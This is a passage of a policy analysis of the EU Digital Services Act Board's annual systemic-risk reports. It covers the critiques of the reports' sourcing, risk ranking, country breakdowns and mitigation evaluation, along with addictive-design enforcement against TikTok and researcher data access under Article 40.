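In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's design. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law, and the company can respond before any final decision. According to the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, the Commission found that infinite scroll, autoplay, persistent notifications and highly personalised recommender systems could harm users' well-being, including that of minors. Later that month the Commission opened proceedings against Shein over features that reward activity with points. In 2026 it also issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design.

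Article 34 does not mention addictive design, and Eurochild partly blames gaps like this for providers neglecting the subject. The European Parliament raised concerns about such designs in a resolution of 12 December 2023. The DSA Observatory's article argues that the law's category on well-being strongly suggests that the law covers designs with addictive effects. A final decision against TikTok on these grounds would show that the Commission is prepared to enforce that reading.

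The second edition appeared about five months after the TikTok findings. It quotes TikTok's remarks on extended use but does not mention the findings.

The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against four pornographic platforms as part of its work to protect minors. In its April statement, the European Board for Digital Services said it had submitted its views on these cases and on TikTok's. It considered that evidence from researchers, civil society organisations and national authorities supported the Commission's findings. The Board thus took a position on the evidence against particular companies, which it declines to do in its annual reports.

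## How the first report was received and whether it does its job

In their announcement, which appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the regulators called the report a "reference point" for understanding systemic risks and the first in an annual cycle. They expected the series to show which risks persist. They also said that future editions would "expand on" best practices once more data existed on which measures work, although the first edition had not identified any best practices.

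The Board had some reason to wait. In *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, Jóźwiak (2025) counted 14 Commission proceedings under the DSA eight days after the first edition came out. The Commission had not yet found any company in breach, and only the cases against AliExpress and Temu had reached preliminary findings about systemic risks. Both cases dealt with consumer protection, so the Board had no ruling to draw on for hate speech or elections.

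But the Commission had recommended measures elsewhere. In February 2025 it described the Code of Practice on Disinformation as "a strong set of mitigation measures", and in July it published its guidelines on protecting minors. The Board also concluded that the code could become a significant benchmark for compliance. So the Board could probably have called some of these measures good practice in November. In the second edition, the Board writes that it does not single out any practice as best or good "across the board". That is reasonable, since a measure that suits TikTok may not suit Amazon, but the Board could still name good practices for one type of service.

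The first edition does not provide guidance on effective mitigation or highlight best practices. Albert had expected it to do both, writing in December 2024 that these were aims of the Board and the Commission.

### A quiet reception

Both editions seem to have drawn few public reactions. Eurochild welcomed the first, while Watolla, of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, criticised it, as did Liberties and EPD in a joint paper. No provider or industry association appears to have published a response. Companies had little reason to object, since the Board neither judged them nor asked them to change anything. Agence Europe noted impatience in the European Parliament, but it was about the Commission's unfinished investigations.

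The second edition seems to have attracted mostly official notices. For example, Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, calls it "structured and evidence-based" in *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026).

### Claims without sources

Watolla's April 2026 paper is the most detailed critique of the first edition. She first complains that readers cannot trace the report's claims to their sources. The Board listed the providers' documents in detail but described the outside research it used only as "the best available information". The annex gave a brief overview of sources instead of a full bibliography.

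Watolla gives the example of risks concerning the treatment of public figures, which the Board attributed to "several" providers and civil society organisations. If the Board had named them, readers could have seen whether the problem was confined to social media or also affected search engines.

The second edition gives page numbers for its quotations from providers and has an annex of studies and other resources. But the annex does not help readers check a particular sentence. In its discussion of illegal products, for instance, the Board reports that "some CSOs" think platforms' monetisation policies may indirectly finance criminal organisations. Readers cannot tell which civil society organisations made this serious claim or what evidence they had.

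Article 35(2) does not require footnotes, so leaving them out is a weakness of method rather than a breach of the law. It makes the Board's work harder to correct, because readers cannot go back to the evidence and argue that the Board misunderstood it.

### Why ranking is hard

Watolla also objects that the Board lists risks without showing which are more prominent. She compares how three services rated illegal content in their 2024 risk assessments:

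| Service | Risk | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Intellectual property violations | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Intellectual property violations | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
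| Pinterest | Illegal content | Medium | Low |

The order depends on whether the Board uses the ratings from before or after mitigation. Before mitigation, Facebook rates child abuse material as the worst of the three problems. After mitigation, it gives all three the same rating, so copyright violations would rank alongside child abuse. The fall from tier 5 to tier 2 reflects Meta's own opinion of how well its measures work. Liberties and EPD found that Meta publishes no data that would let outsiders check such opinions.

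Comparing companies is even harder because nobody can tell whether Pinterest's "low" is better or worse than Facebook's tier 2. Although Meta and X both rate severity on five levels, X considers how reversible the harm is, while Meta considers which groups it affects.

Providers also divide up the risks differently. Broughton Micova (2024), in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, found that Google worked from 40 separate risk statements and Amazon from four broad categories. TikTok reduced public health to medical misinformation. If the Board counted the providers that reported a public health risk, it would be grouping quite different risks together.

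Figures on content moderation, a possible alternative to self-assessment, have problems too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the eight largest social media platforms after the Commission introduced rules to harmonise their transparency reports. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness.

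The Board could have taken a simpler approach and counted how many providers rated each risk highest, before mitigation, on their own scales. This would not require a common scale, although someone would have to match the providers' risk categories by hand. The counts would still depend on companies' own assessments, but they would be more informative than "nearly all providers".

The first edition identifies risks but hardly assesses them, although Article 35(2)(a) requires both. In the second edition, the Board singles out risks to minors, but it neither explains how it reached that judgement nor ranks the other risks.

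### Risks that have materialised

Watolla's objection that the Board neglects foreseeable risks appears to be based on a misreading, because the Board said it was leaving out the risks that had materialised.

That choice is a separate weakness, because providers have to assess actual as well as foreseeable harm. If the Board had done what Watolla accuses it of, readers would know much more about how often people get hurt.

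### No breakdown by country

Watolla also objects that the first edition has no breakdown by Member State, which Article 35(2) requires where applicable. The Board acknowledged that some risks probably differ between countries but did not return to the subject.

In the second edition, the Board gives interface design as an example of a risk that is much the same everywhere. This is plausible, because an endless feed works the same way in every country. But the Board also writes that risks from illegal content and to civic discourse may vary between Member States, partly because national laws define illegal content differently. A breakdown by country would therefore make sense for those risks, yet the second edition does not give one either. It mentions regional and linguistic factors, such as slang that helps drug sellers avoid moderation, without comparing countries.

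Some national evidence exists. *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026), a working paper from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), names Denmark, Hungary and Romania among the countries where coordinated fake accounts and AI-generated content targeted elections. There are too few cases to rank countries, but the Board could at least list them by Member State.

### Measures without evaluation

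Watolla objects that the Board listed measures in the first edition without considering whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, or linking each one to the risk it should reduce. The Board also left out the crisis protocols that LinkedIn, TikTok and X had described, even though it had highlighted disinformation during crises as a risk.

Agence Europe and UKE thought the Board had found the measures effective, despite its disclaimers. *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025), a summary by the law firm ECIJA, also presents the first edition as an assessment of effectiveness.

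The announcement may have contributed to the mistake. The regulators used it to highlight "notable mitigation measures", including software that detects emojis used as code for drug sales, and a journalist could easily take that for praise. The error also favours the companies, which could point to an apparent endorsement from their regulators.

The Board took more care in the second edition. It warns that a company may mention a measure without applying it in a way that reduces risk. It also groups many measures by type of service, which partly answers Watolla's complaint that the first edition only hinted at such differences. But it still names no best practices, although Article 35(2) requires them and provides no grace period. Limited experience will be a weaker excuse for the third edition, because the Commission has since decided the Temu case and issued preliminary findings on addictive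 design.

### Who gets the blame

Liberties and EPD also criticise the first edition for dwelling on disinformation, foreign interference, impersonation and deepfakes in its pages on elections and public security. The Board acknowledged that platform design could play a part, but the two organisations found that its overall account resembled the one companies prefer, in which bad actors misuse a neutral service.

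The second edition is more direct in places. In the section on minors, the Board writes that business models built on engagement may lead providers to make design choices that worsen risks. However, criticism of the first report was mainly about elections.

Liberties and EPD also fear that providers will read the Board's restraint as "regulatory patience" and make only small procedural changes. Their study cannot test this because the first edition came too late to influence the assessments they examined. Those assessments became public in the same month as the first edition, and Google and LinkedIn had dated theirs August 2025. The 2026 assessments are the earliest that could show whether providers responded this way.

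The two organisations want the Board to set benchmarks and explain how to measure effectiveness. Some of this goes beyond Article 35(2), which requires best practices but not compliance standards.

### The censorship dispute

The first edition appeared during a dispute with the United States over whether the DSA restricts free speech. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested that the DSA was "institutionalizing censorship", as Lawfare reported, and the Commission rejected the charge. Scott reads the first edition partly as a reply. He calls it "inherently political" and notes that the regulators often present the DSA as a protector of free expression. The regulators also warn that platforms may harm civic discourse by removing too much content, which shifts the accusation of censorship from governments to companies.

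This is plausible but hard to prove from the text. Article 34 lists freedom of expression among the rights that providers must consider, so the Board would have had to discuss excessive moderation anyway. Scott's better evidence is the repetition, which a critic from the opposite side also noticed. Brussels Signal's *EU 'disregards censorship concerns' in review of online policing law* (2025) reports that the regulators "repeatedly stressed" fundamental rights, yet takes their list of risks as proof that they expect platforms to suppress lawful speech.

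That article is a poor guide to how the report was received. It relies on ADF International, a Vienna-based advocacy group, which complains about the Commission's "review of the DSA" and its plan to address free speech in 2027. Those complaints better fit a separate review by the European Commission (2025), dated 17 November, which covers matters such as the user threshold for very large services. ADF also cites a warning from more than 50 NGOs that terms such as "systemic risks" and "disinformation" are too broad, which is relevant to the Board's work. If the Board explained what makes a risk prominent, critics could at least dispute its criteria.

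### When companies change their wording

The Board remains dependent on what companies choose to disclose, and some of them have changed how they write about sensitive subjects. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared the 2025 risk assessments with earlier ones and found several changes among US companies:

- Meta renamed "hate speech" as "hateful conduct" and added a caveat that society has not agreed on what counts as misinformation.
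- Google replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" and cut several passages on efforts to counter them in elections.
- LinkedIn moved health misinformation out of the body of its report, leaving it only in an appendix.

X changed little, although its owner has been among the DSA's loudest critics. TikTok, by contrast, added gender identity to its hate speech categories and named COVID misinformation as a concern.

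Bernard connects the changes to pressure from the Trump administration, but cautions that a company may also cut a passage to save space. Some of the changes do reflect new policies. Early in 2025 Meta began allowing more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and trans people. YouTube removed gender identity from its hate speech policy, a change that Google's report does not mention.

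The second edition draws on these assessments. The Board indicates how prominent a risk is largely by how many organisations mention it, so a company can make a risk look less common by no longer writing about it. Someone comparing editions could then mistake a change in wording for a change in what users see. This is a problem for a series meant mainly to show trends.

CSOs can fill some of the gaps. In the second edition's boxes on illegal products and on well-being, only CSOs raise concerns about monetisation policies. Bernard also found surprisingly little new material on generative AI from companies other than Google. This helps explain why outsiders supplied most of the comments on platforms' own AI tools. But CSOs usually see a platform from the outside, so their evidence cannot replace companies' internal data.

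### What access to data could add

Article 40 of the DSA could give independent researchers some of that data. Article 40(12) requires providers to let eligible researchers use data that is publicly accessible on their services. Article 40(4) lets researchers apply for non-public data. If they pass the vetting, the Digital Services Coordinator in the provider's home country sends the provider a formal request. The researchers' work must help to explain systemic risks or assess whether mitigation measures are adequate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute described both kinds of access as important complements to risk assessments and audits.

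Suppose a team obtained records of what TikTok recommended to 15-year-olds in Poland before and after a change to its recommender system. The team could measure whether the teenagers saw fewer self-harm videos. If others repeated the study in Spain, the Board would have evidence on a mitigation measure and figures for two Member States, without depending on how TikTok describes the risk.

Progress on data access has been slow. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for Article 40(4) only in the summer of 2025 (UKE, *Press release from the European Digital Services Council following its 14th meeting*, 2025). The first edition's reporting period had ended in February, too early for any research under those rules. In that edition, the regulators predicted that mandatory data access would improve their understanding of systemic risks. The European Board for Digital Services was still waiting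 for such evidence in July 2026, when it wrote that data from Article 40 could give later editions a stronger scientific basis.

Access to public data has also been disputed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access that Article 40(12) requires. According to the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. In late April X submitted an action plan that covers its advertising repository, among other things.

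Even if access improves, researchers will choose their own subjects, and nobody can expect them to cover 25 services in 27 countries. Broughton Micova predicted that the published risk assessments would be most useful for helping researchers decide which data to request. The Board could also help them decide by listing the questions it could not answer.

The Commission and the coordinators in providers' home countries can also demand data under Article 40 to check compliance, and they already hold the unredacted risk assessments. Confidentiality would limit how much of this the Board could publish, but the Board could still report totals and trends without exposing any company's trade secrets.
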